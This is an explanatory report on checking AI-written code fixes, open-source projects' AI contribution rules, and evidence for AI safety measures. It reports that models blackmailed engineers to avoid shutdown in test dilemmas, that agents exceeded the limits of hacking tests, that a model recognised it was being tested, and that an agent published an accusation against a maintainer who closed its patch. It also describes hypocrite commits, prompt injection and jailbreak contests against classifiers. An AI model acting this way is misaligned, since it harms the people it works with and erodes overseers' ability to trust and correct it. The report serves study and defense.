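The researchers calculate that if 83% of incoming patches are correct, 91% of those that Opus accepts at high effort will be correct. That figure falls to 67.5% if half of incoming patches are correct, and to 58% if only 40% are, which is hardly better than the result from a check that passes half of the unsound patches. The review is cheap enough to be worth running, but it can't replace the other checks.

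The models may have done better than these numbers suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stronger test may check for something that wasn't in the bug report, so accepting those patches could have been reasonable. The patches were for ordinary bugs, not security flaws. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of AI review to check changes, so they had no obvious reason to make the reviewers look bad.

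Asking the same model to review a patch again is unlikely to help. When Shen, Zhang and Wang repeated 20 of the high-effort Opus reviews, none of the verdicts changed. Memorized fixes may also make reviews less reliable. Opus could reproduce many of the official Django fixes from the bug reports alone, and it accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews that seemed to rely on such memories, compared with 46% in the others. Differences in difficulty between the patches might explain this gap.

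Other AI reviewers are too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on short programming exercises and found that they often rejected correct code, especially when their instructions were elaborate. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave a model written criteria for each bug. The model rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the test for the bug, and about a quarter of its reasons for rejection concerned the root cause. Some of the rejections resulted from mistakes by the model or faults in the criteria.

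### Whether a confident description sways them

AI reviewers respond to what people tell them about the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed eight models identical code with different surrounding text. They told the models that the author was either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, or that an earlier analysis had found the code either safe or vulnerable. They also varied the task, from confirming that the code met security standards to looking for threats.

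All eight models changed some of their verdicts. The wording of the task shifted verdicts the most, with an average effect of 33.2% on the researchers' measure, compared with 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. Alarming text made the models flag more vulnerable code but also more safe code, so their flags were no more accurate. Sometimes a model switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" but could not identify the actual flaw.

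The evidence on deliberately misleading text is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly refined pull request descriptions until AI reviewers missed 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities. Crude attempts could backfire by drawing more scrutiny. Another experiment, with 100 samples, found that misleading code comments had no significant effect on the most capable models. In a third, removing comments that the model could not verify worked better than telling it to distrust them. A project can therefore have the AI review the code and the stated harm before giving it the contributor's explanation.

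An explanation can also be wrong. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), experts checked 1,756 AI-written bug explanations and found 69.3% incorrect. Each judgment took about three minutes, even with the developers' own fix for comparison. At least two experts judged each explanation, so the work took roughly 178 hours in total.

In an online experiment with 34 developers, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that trust was highest with the most detailed explanations, but developers followed the AI's advice most often when the explanations were moderately detailed. The experiment did not test whether explanations helped them notice bad advice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a review of earlier research that concluded that explanations help only as far as they let people check the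 answer. By that standard, a command that demonstrates the attack helps a reviewer more than a long explanation of why "../" is dangerous.

### Running the code or reading it

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations before approving an AI-written change. The survey did not observe how they actually reviewed code. Anthropic's advice to 1Password, by contrast, put running the code ahead of reading it.

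Running the code first gives reviewers a result that other people can repeat and that doesn't depend on the contributor's reputation or on how well anyone argues. It also catches the reviewer's own misunderstandings. Someone might read the string check and believe it covers every way out of the folder, but the request through the shortcut would show in seconds that it doesn't.

Running the code tests only the inputs somebody tries. In the file tool, tests of `read_file` would never have uncovered the flaw in `search_files`. A reviewer who has read the whole program can sometimes establish something about every input, for example that all file access goes through one function that always checks the path. Shen, Zhang and Wang cite earlier work which found that AI checkers that run code and those that only read it have different strengths and work best together.

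Companies that repair software at scale combine testing with human review. GitLab's *Verifying Security Fixes* assigns verification to the security engineer who first assessed the report, who reviews the code and then tests the fix in a running copy of the product. Google sends open-source projects patches written by its AI agent CodeMender. According to Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, Google first checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes functionality tests, and then its engineers review the patch themselves. Kilian and Ingram call the engineers' review a temporary measure while the service is in beta. Given how many wrong patches pass automatic checks, Google would need strong evidence before dropping it.

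OpenAI's tool repeats the original attack, tries nearby variants and tests legitimate behavior. The user still has to read the changes, look at what remains unproved and decide whether to close the report. This is a sensible design because a list of passed tests does not show which attack routes nobody tried.

### The cost of checking

These checks take time. The 1Password researchers objected that judging a patch for a complex flaw can take as much understanding as writing one. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which reviewers felt responsible for checking the AI patches they were shown. Total review time rose by 3%, though this could have been chance, and the team then hid the patches from reviewers by default.

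The objection is strongest for sound patches. Rejecting a bad patch can be quick, because one working attack is enough. Reviewers can reject the string check within minutes by trying the shortcut request, but to approve the path check they must examine every place where the program opens a file. They can save time by running the quickest tests first. Suppose a full review takes three hours and 40 of 100 patches are sound. Reviewing all 100 would take 300 hours. An automatic check that passes every sound patch and a tenth of the unsound ones would leave 46 to review, which would take 138 hours, plus the time needed to build the check.

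Meta's test similarly reduced the number of patches that experts had to examine from 44 to 12 without discarding a correct one. But it compared each patch with an official fix, which does not exist when a flaw is new. A maintainer can instead compare the patched and unpatched programs on harmless inputs, which will reveal broken features but not a surviving flaw.

Contributors can also supply the proof of concept, the test, and the results with and without the patch for the maintainer to rerun. For a complicated flaw, the maintainer may still prefer to write the fix, but the contributor's tests remain useful because the maintainer's patch has to pass them too.

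## What do open-source projects now require of contributors?

Most large open-source projects accept AI-assisted work if a person understands it and takes responsibility for it. Some also ask contributors to disclose AI use, and a few refuse AI-written code. These rules help maintainers decide which changes are worth reviewing, but they seldom show whether a fix works. Requiring evidence that the fix works is more likely to expose a cosmetic one.

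| Project | What it asks for | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, a version of Linux | No content made with AI help | Authorship |
| NetBSD, an operating system | No AI-generated code without written approval from the core team | Authorship |
| Fedora | Disclosure when a significant part comes unchanged from an AI tool, and a contributor who answers for all of it | Authorship and responsibility |
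| LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers | A person who has read everything and can answer questions about it | Responsibility |
| Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts | A person who understands the change and can explain why it is right | Responsibility |
| curl | Disclosure when AI found a flaw, and a check that the flaw is real | Authorship and evidence |
| Python | No altering or bypassing of existing tests | Evidence |
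| Linux kernel | A human signature, an account of any AI use, and a tested fix for bugs that AI finds | All three |

### The kernel's label for AI-assisted patches

The Linux kernel tried a disclosure label for most of 2026 and then gave it up. At first, Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* told contributors to name the AI agent and the version of the model:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
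```

In July, Corbet (2026, *[PATCH] coding-assistants*) circulated a proposal by Christian Brauner to shorten the label naming the AI model to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that the model's name gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the labels before applying patches. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested listing what the AI had done, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". That would have helped reviewers more, because a reviewer who knows the AI wrote both the code and its tests has a reason to write an independent test.

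Others wanted to drop the label entirely, arguing in the mailing list thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026) that the data was flawed and that nobody had explained why the project was collecting it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior maintainers, objected that the label was already useful for many patches he handled. The writer of one reply in the thread had no interest in statistics but said the label helped in knowing how to review a patch. A participant in the discussion of the shorter label pointed out that nobody could enforce the rule, since a contributor could deny using AI and there would be no proof.

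The kernel's leading developers agreed at a meeting in Prague on October 8 to abandon the label disclosing AI use. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle carried it, or about 10%. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their AI use because they feared hostility. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models.

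If 90 of every 100 patches involved AI and only 10 carried the label, 80 of the 90 unlabeled patches would also involve AI. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from a missing label. Airlie's guess was about contributors, not patches, so the real proportion of patches involving AI may be lower. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman still changed his mind and supported removing the label.

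Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates the change. Linuxiac notes that the kernel's separate guidelines on generated content stay in force. Under these guidelines, published in the Linux kernel documentation as *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, the project still asks contributors which tools they used, what prompts they gave, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. It asks for these details in both the cover letter, which introduces a set of patches, and the changelog, which permanently describes each change. The developers in Prague agreed that the changelog need not record how a patch was made, and suggested using the cover letter instead.

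One critic, in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), complained that nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI introduced a serious defect. This is a loss for anyone studying AI's effect on the kernel. But the record of AI use probably missed most AI-assisted patches, so people could not have relied on it to trace those defects either.

### What a label can tell a reviewer

Even if everyone complied, the two patches for the file-reading assistant could carry identical labels. The same model might have written both the one that looks for "../", which is cosmetic, and the one that checks where the path leads, which blocks access through a shortcut. Reviewers would have to test the patches or read the code carefully to tell them apart.

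A label can still change a reviewer's expectations. If unsound patches were more common among the labeled ones, reviewers could sensibly scrutinize those more closely. The kernel's guidelines let maintainers ask for extra testing or review generated work later than the rest. But reviewers can't learn from the label what to test, and a cosmetic fix written by a human would not have one.

Linebender, a group of graphics projects, asks contributors to disclose AI use in advance, because reviewers will otherwise suspect them of playing it down. According to its policy, language models are good at imitating people who have worked hard on a change, so maintainers feel obliged to give detailed feedback that the contributor's effort does not warrant. Advance disclosure therefore saves reviewers time, even when it reveals nothing about the code.

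Fedora requires less disclosure. LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025) reports that the wording approved in October 2025 requires contributors to disclose AI use only "when the significant part of the contribution is taken from a tool without changes". Someone who lightly edits an AI-written patch could reasonably wonder whether the rule applies. Fedora still published the same wording in August 2026, after the Anaconda incident.

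### A person who answers for the change

LLVM lets contributors use any tool but requires a "human in the loop." Contributors must read all AI-written code and text before asking anyone else to read it, and must be able to answer questions during review. They should also be confident that the work deserves a maintainer's time. The project adopted the rule after what LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* describes as a rise in AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" during 2025.

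Fedora has similar rules. Its *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) makes the contributor the author in every case, responsible for vouching for the work's quality, license and usefulness. The kernel uses an older mechanism, a "Signed-off-by" line in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code. AI agents may not add this line. The person who does must have reviewed any AI-written code and takes full responsibility for it.

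In the AI section of its *Contributing guide*, Matplotlib asks contributors to understand their changes fully and to explain why they are the correct approach. In February 2026, the developers of NuttX, an operating system for small devices, began voting on whether to copy the section into their own guide. One participant wanted wording that would let the project reject bad uses of AI but allow good ones.

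Responsibility rules discourage people from sending work they have not read, and they give maintainers someone to question. Questioning could expose a cosmetic fix if the contributor cannot explain how the patch removes the root cause, but it is less likely to help when the contributor sincerely believes a wrong explanation. Linebender's maintainers say that people overestimate how well they understand code written by AI agents. Contributors can also ask an AI to write their answers, and in the Anaconda case the answers were plausible enough to persuade the maintainers.

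Even a well-known expert who discloses AI use can submit code with serious flaws. In October 2026 Torvalds posted patches written with Claude Code that were meant to speed up the kernel when many processors read the same file. According to Slashdot's summary, he directed the AI's work and ran the speed tests himself, and one artificial test ran 23 times faster. He put his name to the change and said how he made it, but reviewers found a race condition, a bug that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order. He then handed the work to another developer who knew the problem well.

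### The hypocrite commits

In 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested whether somebody could deliberately slip flaws past the kernel's reviewers. They sent a handful of patches under invented names. Each looked like a small repair, but was meant to supply the last condition needed for a more serious flaw. They called such patches "hypocrite commits", a commit being a change recorded in a project's history. A simplified example shows the idea:

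```
start(device):
    if setup_fails(device):
        release(device)              # added by the patch
        return ERROR

caller:
    if start(device) == ERROR:
        log(device.name)             # uses memory already released
```

The added line fixes a real memory leak but introduces a new fault, because it frees memory that other code still needs to write an error message. A test for the leak would pass. To find the new fault, a reviewer has to read the code that calls the function or run a test in which the setup fails.

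The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which kernel developers elect, investigated in 2021 and found that reviewers had caught or ignored every faulty patch. They had accepted one patch, which was correct because its author had misunderstood the code and failed to introduce the intended flaw. A handful of patches is too few to estimate how often such an attack would succeed.

The affair became a public dispute in April 2021, when a doctoral student in Lu's group sent more patches that maintainers found useless or wrong. The student said the patches came from a new code-analysis tool. Kroah-Hartman suspected another experiment, told developers to stop accepting patches from the university and proposed reversing 190 earlier ones. Volunteers then reviewed 435 past commits from the university. They judged most of them correct and found 39, about 9%, that still needed fixing.

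Wu and Lu had not asked for anyone's consent. They argued that they were studying the review process and not the people in it, that a warning would have spoiled the test, and that they had told the maintainers about the flaws before anyone could merge them. The university's ethics board had agreed that this was not human-subjects research. Maintainers replied that they were the subjects, and that strangers had wasted their time under false names. The maintainers had the better argument, because the researchers could have asked the project's leaders for permission without alerting every reviewer, as companies do when they hire people to attack their systems. The researchers apologized and withdrew their paper.

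The kernel project later published guidelines that require researchers to get developers' explicit agreement before experimenting on them. Researchers who send patches must also explain how the problem could arise on a running system, why they believe the fix is correct and how they tested it. Reviewers could not have detected the hypocrite commits from an invented person's signature, but they could have checked answers to those questions.

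### Evidence that the fix works

The kernel now asks for similar evidence from people who use AI to find and repair bugs. For any bug that is not trivial, the current Linux kernel documentation says that the AI assistant must:

1. try to produce a demonstration of the bug, and stop if the bug no longer looks real;
2. write a fix and build the patched kernel;
3. check the fix with the demonstration or by repeating the whole analysis, and discard it if it fails;
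4. say plainly what it could not build, test or reproduce;
5. leave it to a person to review the result and send it.

The document's stated reason is that maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". A contributor who followed these steps would probably have discarded a patch like Anaconda's. The fourth step especially helps reviewers, who can start with whatever the contributor has not tested.

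Fragile patches could still get through. The file assistant's string check would pass the third step, since it blocks the request in the proof of concept and the procedure does not call for testing variants of the attack. Repeating the analysis, the alternative to a demonstration, is even weaker because it lets an AI approve its own fix by reasoning about it, and AI reviewers often accept wrong patches. The document also recommends writing the fix in the same session in which the AI found the bug, to preserve the model's earlier reasoning. This helps if the diagnosis is right, but otherwise the fix is likely to repeat the error, as 1Password's models often did when the researchers gave them a false account of the cause.

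Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* prohibits contributors from altering or bypassing existing tests, which can make a patch look good. A maintainer can check this quickly by looking for changed test files in the pull request and asking about each one. An edited test doesn't prove that a fix is cosmetic, because legitimate changes in behavior sometimes require updating an old test's expected results. The rule also cannot catch a patch that passes unaltered tests because they cover too little, as GenProg's deletions did.

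In *AI guidelines*, Stenberg (2025) asked for help with a written policy for curl because of the growing number of worthless AI-written vulnerability reports. Under curl's contribution guide, people who find a flaw with AI must now say so and confirm that the flaw exists before reporting it. Confirming the flaw should reduce false alarms, but it doesn't test any fix that comes with the report, so a patch for a real flaw can still be cosmetic.

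### Bans and closed doors

Gentoo's council voted in April 2024 to ban contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing concerns about copyright, ethics and quality. In May 2024 NetBSD told its developers to presume that AI-generated code was "tainted" (of doubtful copyright status) and not to add it without written approval. Testing a patch would not resolve the copyright concern, so a project might keep such a ban even if AI-written code became faultless.

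Other projects restrict who can send changes. codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* reports that the makers of Ghostty, a terminal program, decided in January 2026 to close unsolicited AI-written pull requests without discussion. The makers of tldraw, a drawing program, began automatically closing all pull requests from outsiders. GitHub already let projects restrict activity to older accounts, previous contributors or collaborators (people with special access to a project) for up to six months. In February 2026 it added settings that don't expire, which let a project accept pull requests only from collaborators or turn them off.

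These settings are easy to enforce because GitHub records which account sent a pull request, but it cannot detect whether AI wrote the code. They would have stopped the apparent newcomer who sent the Anaconda patch, but they would also stop every real newcomer. They offer little protection against someone who first earns trust, as the xz attacker did.

Whether a ban saves time depends on how long unsolicited patches take to check. In the earlier example, a maintainer could write the fix in four hours. If six in ten AI-written patches are good, a ban saves time when each patch takes three hours to check, but wastes time when contributors supply good tests that cut checking to one hour. This comparison leaves out the harm from bad patches the maintainer misses, which favors a ban, and the value of fixes the maintainer would never have had time to write, which favors accepting patches.

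Torvalds rejects bans on AI tools on principle. When the kernel developer Laurent Pinchart argued that the project still needed clear expectations about AI use, Torvalds answered sarcastically that contributors should give up compilers and text editors too. He expects people to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. This is fair to careful AI users and holds human and AI-written code to the same standard. But Pinchart's concern remains, because maintainers have to find out whether each contributor understands the code. The kernel's rules are stricter than Torvalds' remarks suggest. They let maintainers reject generated work outright, or dismiss a series of patches without detailed review if the sender cannot defend it.

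In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted a small change to Matplotlib meant to make some code run faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the agent's website identified it as an AI and the project had set the task aside for human newcomers. The agent, whose operator was anonymous, then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and arguing that only the code should matter. It later apologized.

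The agent had a point in general, since a useful change is useful whoever wrote it. But Matplotlib had offered the task partly to teach new contributors, and merging an agent's patch would not have done that. Shambaugh later wrote that the maintainers had decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile. They would have rejected the change on its merits too, but only after spending time on it. Shambaugh had told the agent that the balance would shift as AI became more capable and reliable, and that the project's policies would adapt.

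### Do the rules improve what people submit?

Nobody appears to have published data on whether any of these policies changed the quality of submissions. The kernel's 10% figure is the share of patches that carried a label, and it doesn't compare their quality with that of other patches. LLVM has explained why it adopted its rule but has not reported how many nuisance contributions it received afterward.

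Curl is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, but it is hard to interpret. Stenberg began drafting the AI policy in May 2025, yet few of that year's reports described a real vulnerability. The reports improved in 2026, but by then the bounty had ended and AI tools were better, so the policy may have contributed very little.

When developers repair a bug in the kernel, they often add a line beginning "Fixes:" that names the commit that caused it. Researchers could roughly compare patches with and without the AI label by counting how often these lines name each kind. Many unlabeled patches also involved AI, which would hide part of any difference, and people who obeyed the labeling rule may be more careful than those who ignored it. To measure the effect of an evidence rule, a project could introduce it in some components before others, then compare how many accepted fixes in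 each group later needed a second repair.

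## What evidence shows that a safety change to an AI model works?

A safety change to a model probably works if harmful behavior becomes rarer in situations its developers did not train for, and stays rare when skilled people who know about the change try to get around it. A good score on a familiar test is much weaker evidence, because developers can train a model to pass the test without making it safer elsewhere. They also need to measure how much less useful the change makes the model for ordinary users.

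### Why a model is harder to check than code

A reviewer could find the line of code that checks the path in the file-reading assistant, but nobody can point to the numbers that make a trained model refuse a request. Reviewers therefore have to judge the model mostly by its behavior, which can vary between runs of the same prompt.

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents had exceeded the limits of its hacking tests. It reviewed 122 runs and found 19 such actions, all in 10 of the runs. Someone who read ten runs picked at random would have had about a 41% chance of missing all 19.

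The number of runs a tester needs depends on how rare the behavior is:

```
chance of seeing no failures = (1 − r)^n

r = share of runs in which the model misbehaves
n = number of runs
```

If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a tester who tries 100 runs will see no failures 37% of the time. It takes about 300 runs to bring that figure down to 5%.

If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, even three hundred clean runs would be weak evidence of how it behaves in actual use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% when Anthropic tested it for misaligned behavior, meaning harmful actions that its developers did not intend. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model had realized that it was being tested.

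### Training on the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. A summary of its later research puts the blackmail rate at up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this behavior.

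The main tests gave a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it: blackmail, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose original training took place before the blackmail scenario was published.

The researchers first tried the obvious fix, which was to train the model on similar dilemmas. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers that explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and training on those worked much better.

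| Training material for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Good behavior in test-like dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 0–1% |

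(A token is a word or part of a word.)

The last two kinds of training did equally well on these tests. The researchers also ran an automated audit that looked for a wider range of bad behavior. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in the audit, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall score.

Training a model on dilemmas like those in its test is similar to writing a code fix to pass the visible tests. The comparison isn't exact, because the model also learned to refuse in new dilemmas. But it had learned to behave well in one kind of story, and Anthropic wanted it to behave well in general. The training also made the test less useful, since a low score no longer meant that misbehavior was rare elsewhere. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* describes this as "quietly degrading the evaluations as a signal".

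Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, close to the 0% scored by Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. But Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training material, a difference a buyer could not have seen from the blackmail scores.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as one trick for getting past a model's restrictions. They object when the test covers just a sample of a much broader failing.

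### Training that carried over

In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the AI helps them think it through. One sample conversation is about how far a power company should let software respond to cyberattacks without human approval. The blackmail test is very different because the AI itself has something to gain and can act on its own.

The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misbehavior on the tests was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

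The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Together, these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. But a model that still blackmails people in 19% of such tests is not fixed, and they expected to need more material and other methods.

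Some results suggest that the good behavior depended on the AI being called Claude. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and the gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

This is good evidence that some kinds of training carry over better than others, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic designed the training, the tests and the audit. The researchers compared many versions of their training data on the same dilemmas, so the best version's score may be partly luck. The separate audit reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Anthropic also made several other changes to its training before Opus 4.5, so it is hard to say how much of that model's improvement came from these methods. Kutasov and colleagues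 acknowledge that they cannot rule out harmful behavior in situations they did not test.

Other researchers have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on an experiment that added documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs partway through a model's training. The documents about bad behavior made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests of chatbots and agents, the kind of document made little difference. Anthropic and OpenAI used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't contradict each other. Still, the results mean that a developer can't assume the method will work on a new model, and should treat a new training fix as narrow until somebody has tested it in situations its developers did not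 have in mind.

### Tests that respond to the defense

A fixed test runs the same attacks against every defense. It takes little effort to run and lets researchers compare many defenses on equal terms, but it often makes a defense look better than it is, because attackers can change their methods once they meet a defense. In an adaptive test, people who know how the defense works try to defeat it.

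In the 2010s, many papers proposed defenses against tiny changes to a picture that could make an image-recognition program mistake one object for another. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly showed most of these papers to be wrong. The paper attributes much of this to the difficulty of testing security properly and gives advice on how to do it.

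*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) described new attacks on thirteen published defenses. The researchers read each paper, and the code when necessary, to find weaknesses that the original tests might have missed. They added that the ideas behind the defenses might still have merit. A failed retest shows that the original evidence was inadequate, but an improved version of the same defense may work.

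Many people who build defenses for language models have repeated the mistake. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested 12 well-known defenses with attacks adapted to each, and all of them failed fully or substantially. According to the paper, language model defenses are tested less well than image defenses were a decade earlier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Google researchers, similarly warns that attackers who know about a defense will look for ways around it. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, as in the web page that misled the file-reading assistant.

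*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive tests of several prompt injection defenses on two small open models. On one model, attackers' highest success rate against each defense averaged 21.7% in fixed tests and 41.8% in adaptive ones. On the other, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defenses with the best fixed scores let through up to half of the adaptive attacks, so someone choosing a defense by its fixed score could pick a weak one.

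Some newer defenses use ordinary code outside the model to limit what an agent can do. Reviewers can read that code, but most of the evidence for these defenses still comes from fixed tests, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). The paper compares the field's confidence in them to its confidence in earlier defenses just before those failed. With one such defense, CaMeL, an agent completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark, compared with 84% without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated a weakness that it still has, which is more useful to a reviewer than another high score.

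An adaptive test is only as good as the people or programs attacking the model. A company could hire inexperienced testers, give them one afternoon, and truthfully report that they found nothing. In November 2026, AISI published a case study of a similar problem with monitors, which watch AI agents for signs of bad behavior. It found that the way testers choose attacks can undermine a claim that a monitor is reliable.

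### Is red-teaming security theater?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked this question when companies and governments were first promoting red-teaming as an answer to AI's risks. They surveyed recent exercises and research, and found it unclear what red-teaming meant or what role it could play in regulation. They thought red-teaming was valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to security theater. They also listed questions to guide future exercises.

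Criticism of AI red-teaming was fair at the time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI had heard of red-teaming unless they had worked in the military or computer security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet. A company could announce that it had red-teamed a model without saying who had done it, how long they had spent or what would have counted as failure.

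Practice has improved since then. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes what its testers learned from attacking complete products, partly to respond to doubts about whether such testing works. Some developers now publish how many hours and attempts their tests involved, pay outsiders for successful attacks, and let government institutes test their safeguards. Readers can compare the hours and attempts across systems and see when a test was too small to prove much.

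*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* found that red-teaming was still too narrow in 2025, because testers concentrated on flaws in the model and neglected the wider system. Red-teaming is best at finding failures, and it becomes theater when a company treats a short or poorly designed search that found nothing as proof of safety.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence for one of its safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions, and a universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden questions in a subject. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks because an untrained person trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need reliable answers to many questions.

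In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answer as it appears. The second can stop an answer partway through. Both learned from AI-written examples based on a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The researchers call this list a constitution, but it is separate from the one that describes Claude's character.

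Researchers tested two versions in different ways. For the first, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions. About 183 people took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. The researchers told them how the system was built, so this was an adaptive test. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for normal use.

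The second version was practical. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations, about 19 of the 5,000 tested, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. At this stage, Anthropic had shown that the nearly unusable first version could withstand thousands of hours of human attack, but had not yet shown that a practical version could.

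The 86% baseline comes from a test the researchers built from prompts that had worked on an unrestricted model, so it doesn't estimate how often real attackers would succeed. On a sample of the human testers' prompts, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers only 14% of the time, probably because the testers had reworded many of their questions to get them past the classifiers. The prototype's classifiers reduced that rate to 0.5%. Both tests showed a large benefit, but a company that published only the rate after the change could make its safeguard look better by choosing weaker attacks.

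Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the contest set universal jailbreaks as its goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The paper reports some partial successes. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the lower level of detail, though the researchers thought that many high-scoring answers had exploited the grading system and contained less useful information than their scores suggested. The contest also uncovered a mistake that testing the classifier alone would have missed. The software around the classifier let through a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer.

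Later testing found more weaknesses. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges one universal jailbreak from its bounty program. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe further attacks on a system of the same design. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, including four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question in half the normal detail. The 2025 result held for the people and time involved but was not a lasting property of the design.

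### The 2026 version

Anthropic's new system first runs a cheap check on the numbers that the model computes as it writes. If this check finds something suspicious, a second classifier examines the question and answer together. Cunningham and colleagues compared the new system with the older design and with two intermediate ones:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
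|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer checked together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| New system | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost, which makes the system much easier to leave switched on. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

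In its announcement, Anthropic also credits the new system with an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. These figures come from systems with different rules and settings. In the paper's like-for-like comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of requests, so the reduction was about 32%. The new system also refused slightly more requests than either intermediate system. All these rates are low, but the announcement makes the progress look much greater than it was in the like-for-like comparison.

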